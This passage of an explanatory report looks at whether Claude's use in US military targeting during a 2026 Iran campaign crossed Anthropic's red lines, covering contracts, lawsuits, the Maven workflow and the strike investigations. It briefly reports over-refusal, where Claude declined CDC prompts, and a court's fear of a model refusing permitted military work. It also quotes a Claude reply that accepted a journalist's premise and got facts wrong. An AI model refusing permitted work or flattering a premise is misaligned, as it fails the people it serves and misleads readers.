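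## What Anthropic's red lines cover and what it can see

Amodei (2026) set out both red lines in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, two days before the Minab strike. He named "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons" as uses that Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included and that he thought they should not include now. By fully autonomous weapons he meant those "that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

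He gave a different kind of reason for each. He wrote that mass surveillance of Americans was "incompatible with democratic values" and that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because the best AI systems at the time were "simply not reliable enough" to run them and the necessary guardrails did not exist. He did not oppose such weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. He also said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make AI systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic could therefore relax this red line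 as the models improve.

Anthropic may have been willing to make exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Judge Rita Lin discussed his account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

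Lin's order is also the best public source on the contract terms, which were worded slightly differently and prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". "Warfare" is vaguer than "weapons", so the definition in Amodei's statement is probably the clearest guide to what Anthropic meant.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two red lines.

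In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Then he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other Claude as essential to it.

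According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. The argument was therefore largely about who should set the limits. Anthropic wanted them in the contract, while the Pentagon wanted to be bound only by the law.

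The outcome of that argument matters less to the Minab strike than Amodei's answer to Chang implied. Both sides accepted software that helps people find targets, so even if Anthropic had won completely, the military could still have used Claude in the way Bloomberg described.

Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth followed just over an hour later. But both allowed a transition of up to six months, so the military still had Claude when the war began the next day. The red lines presumably still applied, since Lin found that the military's terms had contained them "at all times".

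### Applying the red lines to the strike

The surveillance line has no bearing on Minab because it protects people in the United States, and Amodei's statement explicitly supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The weapons line covers only systems that both choose a target and attack it without a person involved. The table applies Amodei's definition to some ways the military might have used Claude. No public evidence establishes that the military used Claude in any of these ways at Minab.

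| Possible use of Claude | Does it cross the weapons line? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Claude flags the naval compound as a point of interest, and analysts take over from there | No | People still choose and approve the target |
| Claude summarises an old file and wrongly describes the school as a military building | No | The line does not cover bad advice |
| Claude recommends the building and an officer approves it within seconds | No | A person is still in the loop, however briefly |
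| An officer approves a long list that includes the school without looking at each entry | Probably not | A person approved the attack, but made no separate decision about the school |
| Software picks the building and orders the launch with nobody's approval | Yes | This is what Amodei defined |

The hard case is a person approving a list of 1,000 targets with a single signature. Amodei wrote of taking humans out of the loop "entirely", and that signature is enough to keep a human in it, though someone who thinks a human final decision means a decision about each attack would call it a violation.

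His claim that no red line was violated therefore follows from the text if Claude was helping people find targets, as Chang had described. That supports a claim about the type of use, but not about what the military did that morning.

Anthropic's red lines set no standard for how accurate Claude must be, how long a reviewer must spend on a target or what anyone must do to protect civilians. In the statement, Amodei did promise not to "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". But it isn't clear whether those civilians include foreigners, and he gave the promise as a reason for refusing to supply fully autonomous weapons, not as a separate rule.

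### Anthropic's other rules

An ordinary customer would not have been allowed to use Claude to find targets. The *Usage Policy* on Anthropic's website in late November 2026 bans developing or operating software for weapons functions, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also bans tracking people without their consent, and gives "battlefield management" as an example. The Maven Smart System would be hard to reconcile with either rule. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) already banned designing weapons and using Claude for battlefield management, though it did not mention targeting. The version in force on the day of the strike came between these two.

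However, Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract and safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. This exception appears in both versions of the policy, and ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out*, a third-party record from April 2026, has the same wording. The exception was almost certainly in force in February.

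The public policy can't have applied to the armed forces unchanged, because both versions prohibit interfering with "the operation of military bases", and armed forces usually bomb bases to disrupt their operation.

Lin described the military's terms briefly, saying they had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy and allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. She did not mention targeting. But Michael wrote that the terms "clearly permitted" the use of Claude in warfighting systems during an earlier operation. He was attacking Anthropic at the time, so the two sides seem to have agreed that the contract allowed Claude's use in combat operations.

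Among the other clauses, the ordinary ban on breaking the law is the most relevant to Minab. If the strike was a war crime, as the UN mission had reasonable grounds to believe, any use of Claude to help carry it out might have broken that clause, and would probably also have fallen outside the Pentagon's preferred "all lawful uses". But the military's full terms do not appear to be public, so whether they include this clause is uncertain. The public version refers to the laws of the user's jurisdiction, which for the Pentagon means chiefly American law as its own lawyers interpret it. A breach would not make Amodei's statement false, because he spoke only of the red lines.

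Anthropic sets a standard for human review in its rules for civilian customers but not in its red line on fully autonomous weapons. Under the November 2026 policy, a qualified person with the authority to change Claude's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before a bank refuses a loan or a landlord rejects a tenant because of it. The 2024 policy had a similar but looser rule. Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon doesn't specify how carefully the human in the loop has to look. The military's reviews may still be careful, since it has its own procedures for approving strikes.

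### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Anthropic can do almost none of this on the military's systems. Lin's order describes the arrangement, drawing on declarations from two Anthropic executives.

Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it, partly by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Once the customer installs the model, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. To improve it, the company has to train a replacement, which goes through the tests again.

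Anthropic cannot read what the military types into Claude. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Lin calls the red lines "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon ignored them, Anthropic would have no technical way to stop it and might never find out.

Fortune (2026) gave a rather different impression in February, when it reported that Anthropic enforced the two limits through safeguards built into its models as well as through contracts. The accounts may be partly compatible, because Anthropic's training can lead a model to refuse a request. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. But a model can refuse a prohibited use only if it recognises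 it, and a request to summarise a file about a building in Minab would not necessarily reveal that anyone was planning to bomb it.

The executives' declarations were not neutral, because Anthropic was trying to win a lawsuit. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic's best defence was to show that it had no access at all. The evidence is still strong, because the Pentagon had good reason to contest it and did not. The Pentagon produced nothing to support its claim, and later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

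This supports Amodei's first claim much better than anything he said in the interview. Anthropic did not know how the military had used Claude because it had no way to check. The same seems partly true of other suppliers, since Manson and Chang reported that AI executives generally know little about what the military does with their products.

Lin's statement that Anthropic lacks "direct visibility" leaves open the possibility of indirect visibility. The risk scores suggest that somebody other than Anthropic holds records of how the military uses Claude. The Pentagon, and perhaps Palantir, could presumably search those records and tell Anthropic what they found. Anthropic also has a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, so some of its staff could probably receive a classified answer. Amodei could not have repeated that answer to Chang.

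In describing the arrangement, Lin does not mention any right for Anthropic to inspect logs or be told about accidents. If there is no such right, the company would have had to ask and hope for an answer, and "We don't know" honestly described what it could see for itself. But Chang did not learn from that reply whether anyone had tried to find out.

### The question about an earlier operation

Anthropic apparently once asked about an operation, and the Pentagon held it against the company. In the memo that justified the supply-chain risk designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" during military operations. In a later declaration, he explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software for operations.

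The operation was probably the January raid to seize Maduro in Venezuela, and the software company may well have been Palantir, but Lin named neither in her order. She noted that the evidence did not establish what had worried the executive. It could have been whether Claude was good enough for the task, or whether the operation was legal or moral. Michael did not claim that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

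The episode makes Amodei's remark to investors that Anthropic had "never questioned specific military operations" look too strong. His February statement was more careful, saying that Anthropic had never "raised objections" to one. That wording is still accurate, because asking a contractor a question is not the same as objecting, but the remark to investors is accurate only if "questioned" means "objected to".

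It also suggests why Anthropic might have been reluctant to ask about Minab. An official memo had cited one executive's comment as evidence that the company was hostile. By the time of the interview, Anthropic also had something to lose again, because thirteen days earlier, on 17 April, Amodei had held friendly talks with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos. This is a plausible motive for not asking, but there is no direct evidence that it was the reason, or that Anthropic did not ask.

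### The lawsuits

Hegseth formalized the designation in early March under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results. The California case concerned a law meant to stop an adversary from sabotaging military computer systems, and the Washington, D.C., case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted her finding that the official reasons were probably "pretextual" and that the real motive was "unlawful retaliation". On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had not let the company respond beforehand and had broken the rules for making such a designation.

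The evidence for that ruling showed that the Pentagon's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic himself. He wrote it after Hegseth had announced the designation. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani,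 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract.

That fear concerns how Anthropic might build a model before handing it over. It doesn't depend on the company being able to watch or control a model the military is already using, so the ruling is compatible with Lin's finding about visibility. Neither court had to rule on Minab.

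On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December, so the designation stood under only one of the two laws.

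### Does the military still use Claude?

The Pentagon was still using Claude in the spring and probably in September. In early March its chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, or by the start of September. Lin's injunction eased some of the pressure, but she never required the Pentagon to keep Claude, and the designation under the other law remained in force. On 25 September Huamani reported that the appeals ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude, which suggests that the removal was not finished. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had finished by December.

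Accounts of the contracts conflict too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government's lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and she attributed this to her own injunction. The lawyers were better placed to know, but they were trying to show that the company had suffered little harm.

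Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. In late August the government was still discussing further work with Anthropic on the model.

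## How Claude was used in military targeting

The Maven Smart System's interface is mostly a map showing officers where their own and enemy forces are. They can also plan and order strikes in the system. Project Maven started in 2017 with software that recognised vehicles and people in drone video, and Palantir only announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Saying that the military used Maven is therefore different from saying that it used Claude, but much of the coverage of the Minab strike treated the two claims as the same.

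### From a detection to a strike

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference on 12 March, less than two weeks into the war. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* reproduces his talk with screenshots. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, adds details from Palantir's unpublished documentation. Together with accounts of how the military vets targets, they give roughly this sequence:

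1. Data arrives from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and written reports. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and video and draw a box around anything that looks like, say, a vehicle. A person can confirm or reject the label.
3. An analyst looks at what the software has flagged, which at this stage is only a point of interest.
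4. If it seems worth attacking, the analyst right-clicks on it and chooses "Nominate to board". It becomes a card on a shared board and moves from column to column.
5. Other people check the target, including lawyers.
6. The software ranks the units that could attack it by distance, fuel, munitions and time to target. In the demonstration it picked a Stryker armoured vehicle with a heavy machine gun, a little over four minutes away.
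7. A commander approves the strike, and the order goes out.
8. Sensors look at the site again, and the system records the damage.

Stanley said that the steps he showed had once taken hours, when people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. He did not describe how targets are checked. The column titles in Flecto's screenshots cover planning, weapon matching, execution and damage assessment, but not legal review. Legal review presumably happens within one of the columns or outside the software, but a viewer could easily think that a target needs only a few clicks.

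The demonstration also featured a vehicle just spotted on camera, but buildings usually become targets in a different way. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who said the naval compound at Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The military's AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets.

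For deliberate targets, the process starts with a database maintained by the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) outlines the remaining steps, drawing on The Economist's Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff assemble thousands of possible targets along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders. A three-star commander usually gives approval, or someone more senior does if the target is sensitive. Maven can speed up several of these stages,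 but AI was not needed to list buildings that have been in the database for years.

Much of what the public knows about Project Maven comes from a history by Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who co-wrote the article on Amodei's interview. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the military had identified six points in its decision loop where a person was present. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person's role was shifting to supervision. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Manson did her reporting for the book in 2023 and 2024, so it mostly describes the system before Claude was added.

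### What a language model adds

Claude reaches Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to a customer's data. CSIS lists three tools that run on the platform. Maven Threads lets users upload and analyse documents, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people build new functions without writing code. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a defence analyst's account, says Claude does not perform object detection in Maven, which is the task of image-recognition models that turn pictures into labels and locations.

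Claude could still affect targeting without analysing images or approving targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. For example, if image-recognition models had logged trucks at the same warehouse every Tuesday for a year, a language model could find the pattern, connect it to an intelligence report that mentions the warehouse, and flag the site for an analyst. It could also pass on errors, because a summary of an outdated file reads as smoothly as a summary of a current one.

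According to CSIS, Claude powered all of Maven's language-model features up to the spring of 2026. If a language model helped plan the first day's strikes through Maven, it was almost certainly Claude. But Maven can run without it. In *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would use Maven without Claude after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

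According to most detailed reports, Claude is used early in the targeting process to sort incoming text and help flag points of interest. Some also describe it helping planners simulate battles. None describes it recognising objects in video or approving a strike. A separate recommendation algorithm seems to match weapons to targets, although The Next Web wrote loosely of "Claude and other AI tools" helping with that too.

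### Conflicting accounts of Claude's role in Iran

There is good evidence that the military used Claude somewhere in the campaign. The Wall Street Journal reported it first, and two sources then confirmed it to CBS (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). Manson told Hendrix that her separate reporting had established the same. CENTCOM has been vaguer in public, and its commander spoke only of "a variety of advanced AI tools".

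Claude's role in the strikes on Iran is much less certain. The best on-the-record description came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. He told CBS that the department used Claude for synthesising documents and for logistics, among other tasks, but he was describing its general use and not the strikes.

Almost everything more specific comes from unnamed sources. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* relied on a source directly familiar with Claude's military capabilities. The Post spoke to more than a dozen people for the article that the Inquirer reprinted. Other articles repeated such reports, including Olson's (2026) *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Klare's (2026) *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

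| Account | What it describes | Who or what did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Sifting intelligence reports, summarising them and bringing up relevant information | Claude | One source with direct knowledge |
| The New York Times | Identifying points of interest, but not directly creating targets | Claude, with Maven and other software | The paper's own wording, in an article sourced to officials and people briefed on the inquiry |
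| Albergotti | Scanning and summarising documents | Claude, feeding Maven | Former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign |
| Olson | Intelligence assessments, "target identification" and battle simulations | Claude | The Wall Street Journal's sources |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Suggesting targets, giving coordinates and ranking them | Maven | The Post's unnamed sources |
| Forecast International | Coordinating other parts of Maven, without recommending targets | Claude | Joshi's account and the analyst's inference |
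| Klare | Generating target lists and ranking them | Maven combined with Claude | No source named for this point |
| The Decoder | Suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day | Claude | Apparently a retelling of earlier reports |

The claim that Claude suggested 1,000 targets on the first day appears to be an error introduced as outlets retold the story. In early March the Post reported that "Maven, powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets during planning before the war. The 1,000 figure is the number of targets the military struck in the first 24 hours, according to the opening of the same report as it appears in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Another article on The Decoder's site, *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, reported the two numbers separately. The Jerusalem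 Post made a smaller error by crediting Claude alone with the hundreds of suggestions.

The claim is also implausible. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had spent decades developing targets for a possible war with Iran. Planners added hundreds more in the last weeks before the attack. Some of these may be those Maven suggested, but the first day's strikes would still have drawn heavily on older lists.

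The accounts in the Times and the Post conflict less than they seem to. To an intelligence officer, a target is an entry with coordinates that people have vetted, and the Times reported that officers at CENTCOM had created the coordinates for the school. A program can suggest a hundred sites without creating a target in that sense. But giving precise coordinates and ranking sites by importance goes well beyond pointing out something interesting. If Claude did the ranking, the Times' description understates its role, but the Post's wording leaves open whether Claude or some other part of Maven did it.

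The Times and CBS deserve the most weight on Claude itself, because they distinguish the model from the rest of the system and their descriptions are consistent. Sources for both may have had reasons to slant their accounts. Officials might well play down a technology that the Pentagon was about to make permanent, although in March they had little reason to help Anthropic. The CBS source may have been closer to the company, and didn't mention any ranking of targets, a detail that a friend of Anthropic would prefer to omit. Forecast International is weaker support than it looks, because it calls its picture of Maven's structure "somewhat speculative". Defense One's article is largely a shorter version of the same analysis, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

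Some writers, by contrast, understated Claude's role. The subheading of *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (Baker, 2026), a Guardian essay, says that language models "had nothing to do with the targeting". Kevin Baker, a historian, has pointed out that Maven's software for combining data and assessing damage is older than language models. That is a good reason to look beyond Claude, but it doesn't show that nobody used Claude for targeting in 2026. Applied to the whole campaign, the subheading contradicts most of the reporting.

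Claude most likely read and summarised intelligence and helped analysts find sites worth examining, some of which became targets. Whether it also ranked targets is uncertain.

### The scale of the campaign

US forces hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. The pace then fell to around 290 a day, bringing the total to 13,000 by 6 April. That total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets, according to the White House figures that Klare cites. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same total for one month into the war, which is probably about a week too early.

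Claude's share of this is hard to determine. Chang's figure of 5,000 targets a day seems to come from an official's account in Manson's book. According to a review carried by Techyes, the official said that the technology had taken the US from hitting under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models raised this to as many as 5,000. CSIS identifies the official only as someone from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image-recognition models, and describes the increase from 1,000 to 5,000 as a fivefold gain in targeting speed. GZERO Media (2026) describes it as an increase in the number of targets the military could "process". Processing a target does not mean hitting it, since analysts may reject many of the candidates.

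Even if the official's numbers are accurate, they don't show that the military needed Claude on the first day. The military hit about 1,000 targets that day, a level the official said was possible before language models. Claude may have saved the planners a great deal of work or helped them pick different targets, but we can't tell from the number of targets.

The best evidence that Maven saves labour comes from military exercises in 2023 and 2024. A targeting team of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These exercises also mostly took place before Maven used Claude.

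Maven has grown quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later. That estimate assumes Palantir was right that the number doubles every six months, and that the trend continued. The most the Pentagon may spend under Palantir's contract rose from $480 million to $1.3 billion through 2029, according to *Pentagon AI speeds warfare in Iran strikes, raising questions of accountability* (2026). That limit also covers Maven work other than the Maven Smart System. For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network.

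### How accurate it is

Hardly any figures exist for Maven's accuracy, though there are plenty for its speed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that accuracy could fall below 30 percent in desert terrain, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also caused problems. The figure dates from 2024 or earlier and concerns image recognition, so it is a poor guide to the models of 2026 and does not apply to Claude.

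Newer accuracy figures do not seem to be public. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but supports this with evidence about productivity and the fact that people can check the software's labels. No one has published an error rate for Claude's work on military intelligence, though the Pentagon's own tests of the model may have produced one.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the military introduced Maven's algorithms there in December 2017. It found no evidence that early use of the software had reduced civilian harm. This counts against the promise that AI would make strikes safer, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase, since other things about the campaign may also have changed.

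### The missing records of AI use

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. That month, Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said image recognition had helped identify targets in the operation. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

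When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a military spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson later said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

Given the second answer, the first is nearly worthless as evidence. Investigators will find no indication of AI if they never look for it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's reports on civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. A similar denial about Minab would prove little unless the military explained how it had checked.

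To prove that Claude had a role in a particular strike, investigators would have to find out who proposed the target, who last confirmed it, whether anyone asked Claude about the site or worked from a list it had helped compile, and what Claude's output contained. They would also have to show that someone relied on that output.

Some of this information probably exists. People told Manson that Maven tags every piece of data, which could make decisions easier to trace. The military's version of Claude also records a risk score for each prompt. Officials told The New York Times that the Minab investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame, which is further than the Iraq investigation apparently went. So the military may know far more about Claude's part in Minab than its answer about Iraq suggests.

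Congress knew little more than the public in the first weeks of the war. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he didn't have enough detail to say whether a person always approved strikes, and that he wasn't looking for it (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*). Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said he would push for classified briefings.

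AI's part in a strike can take years to become known. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they had been driving home from work, but the military rejected his claim. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

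### Asking Claude

Shane Harris, a journalist at The Atlantic, asked Claude how it felt about the US military using it to select targets. He read the answer to an audience in Amsterdam, and The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* quotes it. Claude called this use "genuinely troubling" and referred to the deaths of more than 170 children at a school in Tehran. Claude got the location and the number wrong, as the school was in Minab and the figure is about 50 too high.

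Claude's answer to Harris is not evidence of anything the military did, and a denial of involvement would not have been either. The Claude that a journalist can talk to is a separate installation from the one on classified networks, and it has no access to what military users type there. It answers from its training text, anything it looks up online and the wording of the question. Harris's question assumed that the military was using Claude to select targets, and language models often go along with such premises. The mistakes in the reply also look much more like garbled news coverage than knowledge of a target file.

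The New Republic's columnist declined to ask Claude any questions and treated its errors as lies. The columnist also compared Claude with "the missiles it directs", although no reporting shows that Claude directs missiles, and suggested that the military trusted bad data from Claude on the morning of the strike. Claude's mistakes about a news story can't show that the military did so.

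## What investigations found about the strike

No outside investigator has seen the military's records of the Minab strike, and most of the officials who described them to reporters did so anonymously. Videos, satellite images and missile fragments are good evidence of whose missiles hit the school. But to learn why they hit it and what part AI played, if any, the public depends on what those officials have said about an inquiry the Pentagon has not released.

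### Whose missiles they were

On 8 March, Iran's semi-official Mehr News Agency posted a video of a cruise missile hitting the naval compound beside the school. The New York Times (2026) verified the video. Eight munitions experts told The Washington Post that the missile appeared to be a Tomahawk (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer). According to Just Security, a website on national security law, the investigative group Bellingcat matched footage of a Tomahawk to the compound. Experts who examined pictures of fragments for NBC News and CNN found them consistent with a Tomahawk.

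The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. In March Trump called the missile "very generic" and said that other countries buy it. A few American allies do, but Iran and Israel do not. In July Trump suggested without evidence that imagery of the fragments could be "AI generated", Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

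The Mehr video shows a missile hitting the base, not the school, so the case against the United States also depends on timing. The base and the school were both intact in the satellite image from 10:23, and the Times concluded that a precision strike had damaged the school at around the same time as the attacks on the base. A father waiting at the school's front door told the Post that one blast threw him backwards and that two more followed within about ten seconds. Explosions that close together don't look like a single stray missile. According to an Associated Press report in Gulf News (2026), the UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out collateral damage from an attack on the compound.

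So the missiles probably hit the building they were aimed at, and people were wrong about what the building was. A recent picture might have corrected them. Amnesty International (2026) found that an image from 1 December 2025 showed people standing in front of the school and what looked like new paint on its walls and grounds. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that by using outdated intelligence, the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, though Human Rights Watch relied on the Times for the facts about that intelligence.

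The physical evidence has no bearing on AI. A Tomahawk leaves the same crater whether a person or a program proposed the target.

### The first explanations, in March

According to Stewart and Ali, Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal inquiry pointed to US forces. Six days later the Times published the first detailed explanation, citing officials and others who knew the preliminary findings. Its sources said the Defense Intelligence Agency had given CENTCOM outdated data, in which the building's "target coding" still marked it as military. Investigators were also looking at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose satellite images officers are supposed to use to check old entries. They did not yet know who had failed to do so.

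The investigators had also looked into AI. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was a common human one. The officials deserve some trust because they were contradicting a president who was still blaming Iran, but they spoke only eleven days after the strike. On the same day, NPR reported in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) that the formal investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone from planners to the people who carried out the strike. The officials may well have formed their view of the software before anyone had asked the planners how much they had trusted it.

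The Post's sources were less consistent. One said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether anyone had confused the school with it. A third said there had at first been "some confusion on why it was on the target list". It is therefore uncertain how the database labelled the building, beyond marking it as military.

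On 18 March Albergotti reported for Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, and he did not claim that they had seen the inquiry's findings. Much of his article describes the normal procedure for targets chosen in advance. Human reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. Nobody he spoke to could say whether anyone had requested that comparison for Minab.

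The Times' reporting supports Albergotti's main point, that people had got the site wrong. But his headline implies that the fault lay with either people or AI, and a person can make a mistake because he expects a program to catch it. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. His argument may hold for well-designed software with access to the right data, but it isn't evidence about the software CENTCOM had.

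### The July reports

The Associated Press reconstruction, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, drew on US officials, Iranian rights workers, a resident of Minab and researchers abroad. It mostly describes the morning of the strike and makes no finding on AI. Its account of the cause relies on one official with knowledge of the inquiry, who said that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who develop targets never found out.

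According to a Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times also ran and The Decoder summarised, the analyst's 2019 note of the changes was missed because it was made in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. The report discusses AI mainly as a possible remedy. Some targeting experts hoped that software could compare the database with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Decoder's headline mentions both the missed note and the military's use of AI to pick thousands of targets, but its summary does not connect the two at Minab.

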